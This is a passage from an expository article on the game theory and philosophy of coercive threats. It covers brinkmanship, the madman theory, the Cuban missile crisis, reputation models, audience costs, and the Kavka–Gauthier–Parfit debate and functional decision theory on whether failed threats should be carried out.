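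Greater resolve can even make the weak demander less successful. Suppose it would lose 100 in a disaster instead of 200, which raises its critical risk to 0.29. Because bluffing now risks a smaller loss, the target has to refuse more often to keep bluffing from being worthwhile. The weak demander then gets the asset only 15 per cent of the time. Slantchev describes a related effect on the other side. If everyone knows that a state is resolute, an opponent who challenges it anyway looks especially tough, and the resolute state may become more willing to give way.

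Threatening a risk of war instead of certain war does not always gain much. In one of Slantchev's examples, the demander wants to deter an attack. A weak target will hold off only if the risk of war is above 80 per cent, and a tough one will attack regardless. The demander would threaten certain war only if it thought the chance that the target was tough was below 80 per cent. Threatening a risk of war just above 80 per cent raises that limit to about 83 per cent, a gain that Slantchev calls undramatic.

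The gain is larger in the worked example when the demander would lose 200 in a disaster. A threat of certain disaster is then worth making only if the chance that the target will still refuse by mistake is below 17 per cent. A threat that carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster is still enough to make the target yield, and it is worth making as long as the chance of a mistaken refusal is below 29 per cent.

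### The madman theory

In his lecture, Ellsberg listed appearing irrational as one way to make a threat plausible. President Richard Nixon later called this the "madman theory". According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, reports that Ellsberg meant his argument as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

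Ellsberg described two kinds of madness. In one, a leader calculates rationally but has unusual payoffs, such as indifference to the costs of war. In the other, he is unpredictable, so that opponents think him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Unusual payoffs can clearly help. If the demander who would lose 200 in a disaster valued the asset at 400 instead of 40, its critical risk would rise from 0.17 to 0.67.

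Myerson's objection about conditionality applies to unpredictability, since a leader who might do anything might also strike a target that has complied. Schelling's threat mostly avoids this problem because the risk ends, or at least falls, when the target complies. Myerson also says that vague talk of war frightens allies, who may look for protection elsewhere.

McManus also distinguishes madness about one issue from madness about everything. She argues that extreme preferences on a single issue help a leader most, because opponents can expect peace if they concede it. Her example is Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when his opponents at first believed he was extreme only about uniting Germans. She illustrates the other types with Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Qaddafi, but cautions that other factors also affected how those disputes ended.

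Experiments provide more support than history for the idea that seeming volatile or mad helps a leader win concessions. McManus cites psychological studies in which displays of anger or emotional volatility won concessions in negotiations. But someone who concedes in a negotiation exercise does not have to worry that an angry counterpart will attack anyway. She also cites a historical study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. This finding suggests that such a reputation is hard to acquire on purpose, but it does not show whether the reputation would help a leader who had it.

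In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) ran the first large statistical test of the madman theory, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. She reported that such a reputation harmed general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges before a crisis begins. Within crises it was sometimes harmful too, though it could help under certain conditions. McManus later corrected a coding error that affected all the main results, and said that most of the changes did not alter her conclusions. The test cannot fully separate cause from effect, since newspapers may call a leader mad because he keeps getting into conflicts.

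Her explanation fits Myerson's objection. In a talk summarized in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, she argues that perceived madness makes threats more credible but commitments to peace harder to make, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, some of which could reach Washington. President John F. Kennedy's government considered air strikes and an invasion, but chose a naval blockade. Slantchev argues that the blockade left the next dangerous step to the Soviets, who would have had to start a fight to get ships through it. The Soviets respected the blockade and later agreed to remove the missiles.

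Most scholars agree that the danger of war helped to produce this result, but they disagree about where the danger came from. Schelling attributes part of it to events that neither leader could fully control. Another reading puts more weight on what the Americans might do deliberately. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) describes the crisis as an elaborate series of threats leading to a private ultimatum, in which the United States threatened limited but risky and decisive action if the Soviets did not meet its terms.

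In one version of Slantchev's blockade game, the Soviets get a payoff of 5 if they run the blockade and the Americans give way, −2 if they respect it, and −10 if there is war. They should respect the blockade if they think the probability that running it leads to war is above their critical risk of 7/15, or about 0.47. This threshold is the same whether they expect war to come from an order by Kennedy or from a panicking ship's captain, so the Soviet retreat does not show which of the two they feared.

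The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged the belief that leaders "lose control" of events and stumble into war. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, recounts his observation that important American conclusions about nuclear weapons depend on this belief, including Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. If leaders can always stop in time, brinkmanship is only a threat of deliberate war, and the original problem of making that threat credible remains.

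Some events in 1962 suggest that control was incomplete. Athenarium's *Brinkmanship and the manipulation of shared risk*, a blog essay, gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59, which might have fired a nuclear torpedo after the US Navy dropped depth charges on it. This is evidence that the danger was real, but weak evidence that the danger worked as a threat, because Washington did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon. The loss of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October is better evidence, because Soviet officers shot it down without Moscow's approval and both governments learned of it while they were still negotiating.

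## Reputation and costly signals

So far the demander has threatened one target, once, but many demanders make repeated threats to targets who see what happens to one another. They may therefore have a reason to carry out a threat that has failed, since doing so might make the next target believe the next threat. Myerson points out that a state may use force against even a minor provocation if its leaders think the demonstration will deter other attacks. Game theorists found it surprisingly hard to explain why such a demonstration would deter others, and political scientists still disagree about whether it does.

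### The chain-store paradox

In 1978, Selten described a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of twenty towns. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. If one enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Backward induction rules out fighting the first few entrants to scare off the rest, even though that seems the obvious strategy.

The same thing happens in the worked example if the demander threatens twenty targets in turn. Once the twentieth target has refused, there are no later targets to influence, so the demander backs down to avoid losing 10. The twentieth target knows this and refuses, whatever happened to the others. Harming the nineteenth target therefore cannot influence the twentieth, so the demander backs down there too, and the nineteenth target also refuses. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to the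 first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the store had fought every previous entrant, the next one would still confidently expect it not to fight.

Selten did not expect real people to behave like this. He argued that people make decisions at several levels of rationality, and that someone can understand the induction and still not act on it.

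The induction works only if there is a last target that everyone can identify. Suppose instead that each target is followed by another with probability *d*, and that targets yield to a demander that has never backed down and refuse one that has. By inflicting the harm, the demander loses 10 now but preserves an expected 40*d*/(1 − *d*) from later targets, which is worthwhile if *d* is above 0.2. But open-ended games like this have many equilibria, including one in which every target refuses and the demander always backs down.

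A reputation can also survive when the players know when their dealings will end. In an example from Myerson, two players first play a game in which each could gain 20 by turning on the other. They then play a second game with two equilibria, one worth 50 to each player and the other worth 20. If they expect to reach the better equilibrium only after treating each other well, a player who turns on the other gains 20 in the first game but loses 30 in the second. This expectation is credible because neither equilibrium requires a player to act against their own interest. In a standoff with an ordinary demander, the last refusal can have only one result, so that result can't depend on how the players behaved earlier.

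### How a small doubt restores reputation

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by making the targets slightly unsure of the demander's payoffs. The worked example has two targets, each of which initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the demander is tough, meaning that it always carries out its threats. Otherwise the demander is ordinary, with the usual payoffs.

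An ordinary demander would back down if the second target refused, because there is no third target. The second target therefore yields only if it thinks the chance that the demander is tough is above 0.4. If it has learned nothing new, it still puts that chance at 0.2 and refuses.

If the first target refuses, a tough demander inflicts the harm. An ordinary one can back down and reveal what it is, or pay 10 to imitate a tough one. In equilibrium, it cannot always do the same thing:

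- If ordinary demanders always backed down, inflicting the harm would prove toughness and the second target would yield. An ordinary demander would then gain 30 by inflicting it.
- If ordinary demanders always inflicted the harm, the second target would learn nothing from it and would still refuse. An ordinary demander would have lost 10 for nothing.

An ordinary demander therefore inflicts the harm with probability 0.375. The total probability of harm after a first refusal is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. A second target that has seen the harm raises its estimate of the probability that the demander is tough to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves it indifferent between yielding and refusing. It yields a quarter of the time, which gains the demander 10 on average, the same amount it lost by inflicting the harm.

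The first target can work this out before it answers. It would lose 50 on average by refusing and 40 by yielding, so it yields. If it had been the only target, it would have lost an average of 20 by refusing, so it would have refused. An ordinary demander therefore collects 40 from the first target without harming anyone. It gets nothing from the second, because the first target didn't refuse and so the second has learned nothing about what kind of demander it faces.

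The first of two targets yields if the initial estimate of toughness is above 0.16. To see why, call that estimate *t*. Harm has to raise the second target's estimate to 0.4, so the total probability of harm after a first refusal is *t*/0.4, and the first target yields if this is more than 0.4. Each extra target multiplies the requirement by another 0.4, so with *n* targets it is 0.4 to the power *n*:

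| Targets still to come, including the present one | Estimate of toughness above which the present target yields |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 5 | about 1% |
| 10 | about 0.01% |

When a demander faces twenty targets and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is tough, the first thirteen targets yield and an ordinary demander expects to collect 520. If the targets were certain that it was ordinary, it would collect nothing. Its reputation weakens only near the end, when too few targets remain to make defending it worthwhile.

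Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, the established firm always loses by starting a price war, but entrants suspect that it might be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As that suspicion shrinks, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the chance that one would deter later entrants stays above some fixed level. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can survive even if every entrant knows the established firm isn't following such a rule, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it too.

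Milgrom and Roberts give the real example of shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. American and British government studies in the early twentieth century found many instances. Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter future rivals or only to hurt the present one.

Reputation is powerful in these models partly because it is fragile. A single retreat convinces every later target that the demander is ordinary, so the demander has a lot to lose by retreating. Kreps and Wilson admit that they "loaded the deck" in this respect. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt to put in players' minds, and game theory does not help with that choice. Their model shows that it can be rational to maintain a reputation for carrying out threats, but we need evidence to know whether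 targets really have the necessary doubt.

### When the target also has a reputation

A target who expects further demands also has a reason to look tough. Kreps and Wilson studied a case in which the same two parties meet repeatedly and each suspects that the other might be the kind that never gives in. Even if neither is that kind, both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will stop first.

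In the version of their model where encounters follow one another almost continuously, one can calculate which side is likelier to give in at the start. If the demander is tough with probability *t*, the two sides are evenly matched when the target is tough with probability *t* to the power *b*/((1 − *b*)*a*). Here *b* is the target's threshold of 0.4, and *a* is the demander's gain from a surrender divided by its loss from inflicting the harm, which is 4, so the exponent is one sixth. When *t* is 0.2, the target would need a 76 per cent chance of being tough to match the demander.

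This is because the demander loses little by fighting: 10 per fight, compared with a gain of 40 if the target surrenders. Compared with yielding, the target loses 60 if it suffers the harm and gains 40 if the demander backs down. If each side is tough with probability 0.2, the target gives in immediately about 74 per cent of the time. Otherwise both sides fight on, and either side, if it is ordinary rather than tough, may give in at any moment.

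A target that will never face the demander again has much less reason to resist. It would be the only target harmed by the fight, while later targets would benefit from learning that the demander was ordinary.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A demander that has had no chance to build a reputation needs another way to show its resolve. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he fails to follow through. He can also sink costs by spending money at once, for example on mobilising troops, that he cannot recover whatever happens next.

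The stake of 11 from the earlier discussion of commitments ties the demander's hands. Compare it with spending 41 in advance on a display of force that makes no difference to the fighting:

| Payoff to an ordinary demander | Stake of 11, lost on backing down | 41 spent in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields | 40 | −1 |
| Target refuses, demander inflicts the harm | −10 | −51 |
| Target refuses, demander backs down | −11 | −41 |

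Unlike the stake, the spending does not change what an ordinary demander would do after a refusal, because the demander has lost the 41 either way and still saves 10 by backing down. Sinking costs can therefore help only by showing what kind of demander is spending.

A costly display works as a signal only if some demanders have more to gain than others. Suppose a tough demander values the asset at 80, loses nothing by inflicting the harm and would lose 10 by backing down, while an ordinary demander values the asset at 40. If spending 41 on a display persuades the target to yield, the tough demander gains 39. An ordinary demander would lose 1 even if the display worked, so it doesn't spend the 41, and the target can infer that anyone who does is tough. A display costing 20 would not show that the demander is tough, because an ordinary demander would also spend 20 to get an asset it values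 at 40.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They choose how strong a signal to send, and a signal weak enough for bluffers to copy convinces nobody. Bluffing was possible, however, in the crisis game with the weak demander, where the first step carried a fixed risk. Fearon acknowledged that real crises do not always follow the logic of his models and called the discrepancy a puzzle.

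He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but run a greater risk of war. The worked example shows how both can be true. Suppose that one demander in five is tough and that one target in ten will refuse whatever happens. If all demanders stake 11, nine targets in ten yield, and the harm occurs 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary demander can expect a payoff of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 = 35. If the only available signal is to spend 41 in advance, only tough demanders send it, and the harm occurs 2 per cent of the time. An ordinary demander sends no signal, is refused and gets nothing.

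Many military measures, such as moving troops to a border, cost money and also make fighting easier if it comes to that. Suppose that a demander would lose 10 by inflicting the threatened harm and 8 in reputation by backing down, so it would back down. If it first spends 5 on a deployment that reduces the loss from inflicting the harm to 6, it would carry out the threat instead. A small contingent of troops abroad can work differently, as a "tripwire". The few American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it much harder for an American president to stay out of the war.

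### Do voters punish empty threats?

The best-known way for a leader to tie his hands is to make a threat in public. If he then backs down, voters may think less of him or remove him from office. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. It corresponds to the sum *F* that the demander forfeits in the worked example. If elected leaders face larger audience costs than dictators, their public threats should be more believable. Many scholars have offered this as a reason why democracies might do well in crises.

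Myerson suggests that voters might want to punish an empty threat because, when a country fails to honour its leader's public commitment, removing him may be its first step towards restoring its reputation abroad. Voters are therefore the final judges of whether a leader has kept his word, although they often care more about resolve than restraint.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist, using experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about a foreign crisis. In some versions the president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to use force and then did not. The difference in approval between the two presidents measures the audience cost, since the country stays out in both cases. Tomz found that respondents penalised the empty threat across a wide range of conditions,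 and that the penalty grew the further the president escalated before backing down.

An experiment of this kind isolates the effect of the broken threat, which is almost impossible to do with real crises. But an audience cost, like the demander's stake, makes a threat credible only if it exceeds the cost of carrying out the threat. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the political cost of going to war. Two further survey experiments, on representative samples, therefore measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. They also varied the president's party, because voters may judge the same decision differently depending on which party's president makes it.

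Public disapproval of empty threats, as measured in a survey, commits a leader only if he expects voters to punish him and they have the means to do so. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, considers expectations and institutions as well as public attitudes. The foreign target must also understand that the leader faces this punishment, or it will see no more reason to believe a public threat than a private one.

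Historical research has found much less support for the theory. Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) found hardly any audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit themselves. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said, and no dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters also cared about national honour and their country's reputation for resolve, whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments did not seem to reason about democracies' threats against them as the theory supposes. Trachtenberg (2012) studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

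President Barack Obama's warnings to Syria show how hard a real case can be to interpret. In *Evading Invasion*, Borghard and Snyder discussed whether Syria's chemical weapons activity would expose Obama to audience costs. In 2013, after a large chemical attack near Damascus, he prepared to strike, asked Congress for approval and then accepted a deal to remove the weapons. Many commentators attacked him for failing to enforce his "red line". But polls showed that more Americans opposed a strike than supported one, so carrying out the threat might have lost him more support than backing away did.

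The historical evidence also has a weakness. If audience costs are large, leaders will avoid threats they might not carry out and will usually carry out the ones they make, so historians would find few leaders whom voters had punished for backing down. The vagueness that Snyder and Borghard observed could mean that leaders fear audience costs. But that vagueness still counts against the theory as an account of how crises work, because a threat vague enough to let a leader back down does not commit him to carrying it out.

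### Do states want to tie their hands?

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, extends this doubt to the whole idea of commitment in foreign policy. Reiter argues that states do not tie their hands, although scholars since Schelling have described alliance treaties, tripwire forces, brinkmanship, mad leaders and automatic launch systems as ways of doing so. States prefer flexible commitments, because a binding one could drag them into "the wrong war". Much of the book's evidence comes from the most prominent crises and conflicts of the Cold War.

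The arithmetic best supports Reiter's argument when war would be ruinous. The demander that would lose 200 should bind itself only if a mistaken refusal is very unlikely, and few governments could be that sure of an opponent during a crisis. A state with little to lose might still bind itself to carry out a threatened trade sanction or small air strike.

Schelling can be right about what a binding commitment would achieve even if, as Reiter claims, states rarely make one. If American troops in West Berlin left the president free to stay out of a war, as Reiter's view implies, the deployment cannot have deterred the Soviets by removing his choice. But it may still have made American intervention more likely, which would be enough to deter the Soviets if they saw even a moderate risk of war as too high.

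### Do past actions make threats believable?

Governments often justify a damaging fight by saying that their reputation is at stake. *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), an influential book by the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, questions whether adversaries pay much attention to a state's past behaviour. Mercer examined three European crises before the First World War and argued that people tend to explain an adversary's behaviour by its character when they dislike what it does, and by its circumstances when they like it. Observers welcome an adversary's retreat, so they attribute it to circumstances and do not conclude that the adversary lacks resolve. If Mercer is right, backing down once harms a state's reputation less than its leaders fear, at least among its enemies.

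In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined whether leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has kept its word before, or by whether it now has the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. He studied German judgements of Britain and France before the Second World War, and Western judgements of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and found that leaders relied mainly on present power and interests. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western leaders still took his threats seriously because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

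This evidence comes from records of what leaders said and wrote while they were deciding, so it bears directly on what they believed. It fits the reputation models better than it may seem. In Kreps and Wilson's model, past behaviour matters only because it reveals something hidden about the demander that will still be true next time. If everyone can already see that a state has the means and motive to fight, others can learn little more from its record. A retreat over a minor issue may also be weak evidence of what a state would do to protect its own territory.

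In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that past actions matter, but that studies of crises miss much of their effect because a strong reputation may prevent crises from starting. An opponent that challenges a state with a strong reputation has presumably already taken that reputation into account, so its officials may discuss other things during the crisis. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used statistics on many disputes to compare how often states faced military challenges after different kinds of behaviour. They found that states that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later.

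In the worked example, too, when the first target yields because it fears what the demander would do to protect its reputation, the record contains no threat carried out and no change in anyone's beliefs. A historian who studied only the refusals would miss the case in which reputation had the greatest effect. The statistical approach avoids this problem, but states that back down may differ from those that stand firm in ways that also invite challenges. A state may back down because its army is in decline, for instance, and then face another demand for the same reason. Researchers can adjust for measured military strength, but not for everything a rival government knows.

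The two sides also measure different things. Press studied what leaders believed during a crisis, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied how often crises began. A record of standing firm could deter some challengers but have little influence on those who go ahead. If so, once a standoff has begun, a demander's present power and interests would be a better guide than its record to whether the target will believe its threat. A demander deciding whether to carry out a threat that has just failed would need to consider how many later opponents will be watching and whether they will see their own case as similar.

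## Whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that has failed

A demander that expects to face more targets may have a reason to inflict the harm after a refusal. The demander in the worked example faces only one target, once, so it backs down to save 10. The prediction that it will back down assumes that a rational agent always does whatever will be best from that moment on. Some philosophers have denied this. If they are right, a rational demander could carry out a failed threat because it had sincerely intended to. A target that knew this would believe the threat even with no stake, delegate or machine behind it.

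The argument arose over nuclear deterrence, where the demander is a country that threatens to retaliate and the target is its possible attacker:

1. Sincerely intending to retaliate may be the best way to prevent an attack.
2. If so, it can be rational to form that intention.
3. If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it when the occasion comes.
4. It can therefore be rational to retaliate after an attack, even when retaliating does no good.

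The first premise holds only in special cases, which Kavka (1978) set out in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. The demander probably needs a real intention to retaliate, because the target would see through a bluff, and that intention must be very likely to deter. Retaliating must not do much more harm than the attack. Once the attack has happened, the demander must have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, for instance because millions of civilians would die. Kavka thought that few real cases meet all these conditions, since bluffing usually has a good chance of working. A nuclear power that feared leaks and spies might meet them.

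### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier defended the whole argument in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). He held that whether an act is rational depends on whether it was rational to intend it. In the worked example, a sincere threat is worth making if the chance of refusal is below 80 per cent. On Gauthier's view, the calculation behind that figure also determines what to do after a refusal. If the threat was a good bet given what the demander knew at the time, the demander should inflict the harm. It may reconsider if events have turned out quite differently from what it planned for, but a refusal doesn't qualify, because the calculation allowed for one.

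Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, explains the attraction of this view with a story adapted from the philosopher David Hume. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both farms together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help. Both lose because the first farmer always chooses whatever will be best from then on. Gauthier concludes that such a person has misunderstood his own reasons. If the farmer could sincerely intend to return the help, and treat that intention as a reason when the time came, he would be better off even after doing the work.

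### The toxin puzzle

Kavka invented a case in 1983 that isolates the third premise. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before the time to drink.

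You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Kavka held that a rational person who knows this cannot form the intention, because people base their intentions on their reasons for acting. A million dollars can make you wish you intended to drink, or wish you believed the earth was flat, but it doesn't give you a reason to drink or evidence that the earth is flat.

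Gauthier thinks the rational person drinks. He imagines that you could have yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the arrangement would be well worth a bad night and a day's illness. Deciding to drink would spare you the bad night, so a theory of rationality that lets you use the couch but stops you from deciding to drink seems perverse.

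The couch example shows that it would pay to be someone who will drink, which Kavka can accept. But a person strapped to the couch has no choice to make in the morning, while someone who has only decided to drink can still leave the vial alone and keep the money. Gauthier has to show that the earlier decision gives someone who is still free to refuse a reason to drink. His best support is that people who reason this way get a million dollars, while others get nothing.

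### Right to intend, wrong to do

Kavka's earlier paper reaches the stranger conclusion that, in deterrence, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He observes that an intention ends one act, forming it, and begins another, carrying it out. The two acts usually deserve the same verdict. In deterrence the verdicts can differ because the intention affects other people before anyone acts on it, and if it works, nobody ever will.

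Kavka argues that a rational and morally good demander cannot form this intention. She isn't good if she fails to treat the conclusive reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and she isn't rational if she treats them as conclusive but is disposed to retaliate anyway. She can only try to become a different person, perhaps through re-education that teaches her to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka calls this self-corruption and compares it to delegating retaliation to the vengeful deputy or the automatic launcher, except that she delegates to her own future self. The attempt might well fail, but she can bluff in the meantime, and even a small improvement in deterrence could justify trying if the attack would be terrible enough.

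Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees that the right intention may lead to the wrong act if deterrence fails. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the actions it requires. Lewis replies that forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, so it can be right to do the first and wrong to do the second.

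Lewis also considers an objection that he thinks Gauthier could have made. To give yourself the intention to retaliate, you must implant a desire to retaliate, because muttering "I shall" will not move you to act. Retaliating then satisfies that desire, so it seems rational after all. Lewis answers that it is rational only in a minimal sense, since it serves one implanted desire at the expense of everything else you want.

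This last dispute makes little difference to the target. In the worked example, a desire for revenge worth more than 10 to the demander would make it prefer inflicting the harm to backing down. A target who knew this would yield, whatever it thought of the demander's rationality. The third premise matters to credibility when the demander has not changed its desires and has only its past intention to go on. If Gauthier is right, that intention can be enough reason to carry out the threat, but if Lewis and Kavka are right, a demander who remains rational will back down, and the target can count on this.

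Philosophers of the time disagreed about whether the intention to carry out a threat and the act itself must be judged alike. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agreed with Gauthier that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Anthony Kenny also linked the two but reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that because massacring civilians would be wrong, intending to do it is wrong too, even as a deterrent.

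Lewis thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence his own country practised, because the paradox requires a leader who knows that retaliation would be useless. After a real attack, a president would know roughly where some of the bombs had fallen, but not how much of the country would survive or how many missiles the enemy had left. A counterattack might be pointless, or it might be the only way to stop the war. Leaders could therefore intend to strike back only if it seemed right at the time. Lewis believed that this would deter an enemy perfectly well, because even a counterattack with a useful purpose would be dreadful. This is plausible for a superpower's arsenal, but it doesn't help a demander whose target can see exactly what the demander would lose by retaliating, and that the demander would gain nothing.

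### Gauthier's change of mind

By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn his defence of carrying out failed threats, though he still thought it rational for the farmer to return his neighbour's help and for a person to drink the toxin. He had noticed that someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it, whereas the farmer who keeps his assurance to return the help is better off than if he had never given it.

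In his example, two farmers share a lane. Both use the stretch nearest the road, and they have always maintained it together. The farmer at the far end decides to stop, reasoning that his neighbour will have to keep the lane open anyway. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have had more work but a good lane, which he prefers to having no usable lane.

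Gauthier therefore proposed a new test. When an earlier commitment rules out what would now be best, a rational agent compares how her life will go if she keeps the commitment with how it would have gone if she had never made one. She keeps it if the first is at least as good. The cases told so far come out like this:

| Commitment | If she keeps it | If she had never made it | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
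| Returning help with the harvest | Harvest done together, then work for the neighbour | Harvesting alone | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
| Inflicting the harm in the worked example | −10 | 0 | No |

A rational demander knows that its threat would fail this test, so it cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier admitted that this was embarrassing, and he partly avoided the problem by considering policies instead of single threats. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts prices. When a competitor does so anyway, the firm compares carrying out its threat with never having had the policy. Suppose that the demander in the worked example has a policy of threatening ten targets, and that eight yield and two refuse. It gains 320 from the eight and loses 20 by harming the other two, so it is 300 better off than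 without the policy. Under the new test, it should carry out both failed threats.

The policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the demander too. If the demander would lose 1,000 by inflicting the harm even once, one refusal would wipe out everything it had gained. It would then do better to abandon the policy. Because it can foresee this, it cannot sincerely make the threat, however unlikely a refusal is. The test therefore rules out threats of mutual nuclear destruction, the kind that started the debate.

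Lewis's objection applies to policies too. When the last of the ten targets refuses, the demander already has its 320, and inflicting the harm only reduces that total. Gauthier would reply that a demander who reasoned this way could not have sincerely adopted the policy. But the demander might have pretended to adopt it, and Gauthier's argument concerns only agents who cannot expect to deceive others.

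### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that it can be beneficial to be irrational, but denied that this makes the irrational acts rational. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) illustrates this with a case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one until he does. If the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them identifying him, but if he refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad. He begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and when the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. The robber also has less reason to fear that a man in this state will remember his number plate.

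It is rational for the man to take the drug but irrational for him to beg the robber to kill his children, even though the drug was meant to make him act that way. Gauthier objects that on this account a rational person has to get around her own rationality, and he prefers a theory under which she does well by being rational. Parfit sees nothing wrong with a theory under which people should sometimes make themselves irrational, as the man should by taking the drug.

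Parfit also asks what would happen if everyone could see everyone else's dispositions. A "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him, could enslave ordinary people, who would give in to avoid destruction. People could defend themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who never give in, even when that is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller who sees this disposition has no reason to threaten them, because the threat would fail and he would then carry it out, leaving himself worse off.

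Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, turns this defence against Gauthier. Two people live on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller who keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, which is the only way he can keep his freedom. Then the bomber, in a lapse of memory, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows that the bomber will do it. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit thinks this is plainly false, and that acquiring the disposition was a good gamble that went wrong.

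The example counts most strongly against Gauthier's earlier position. Under the 1994 test, the islander can hand over the coconut if slavery would have been better than an early death. But then he could not sincerely have become a threat-ignorer, and he would have lost his freedom. Gauthier accepted losses of this kind. He wrote that no account of rationality can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will look best from every point in time.

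### A target that refuses because the demander can predict it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more systematic case for refusing in their paper "Functional Decision Theory" (2017). Under causal decision theory, the standard view behind the backward induction used so far, an agent should choose the act with the best effects and treat everything that has already happened as fixed. Under functional decision theory, the agent should choose the answer to this kind of problem that would lead to the best outcome, given that anyone who has predicted the agent accurately has in effect already worked out the same answer.

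In the "mechanical blackmail" case, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly whether the victim would pay, and starts the program only if he would. The victim receives her blackmail letter.

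Under causal decision theory, the victim should pay, since the blackmailer's program is already running and paying $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. But the blackmailer targets people who reason this way, so the victim ends up $1,000 poorer. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because the blackmailer never sends a letter to someone who would refuse, and that person loses nothing.

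Refusing is a good policy only if it prevents enough threats. If the blackmailer mistakes payers for refusers, and refusers for payers, with probability *e*, a victim who would refuse loses 1,000,000*e* on average, and one who would pay loses 1,000(1 − *e*). Refusing is therefore better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a thousand times. The condition is much easier to meet in the worked example, where a threatened target loses 100 by refusing or 40 by yielding. Against a committed demander that always threatens targets who would yield, refusing does better if the demander would threaten a refuser less than 40 per cent of the time.

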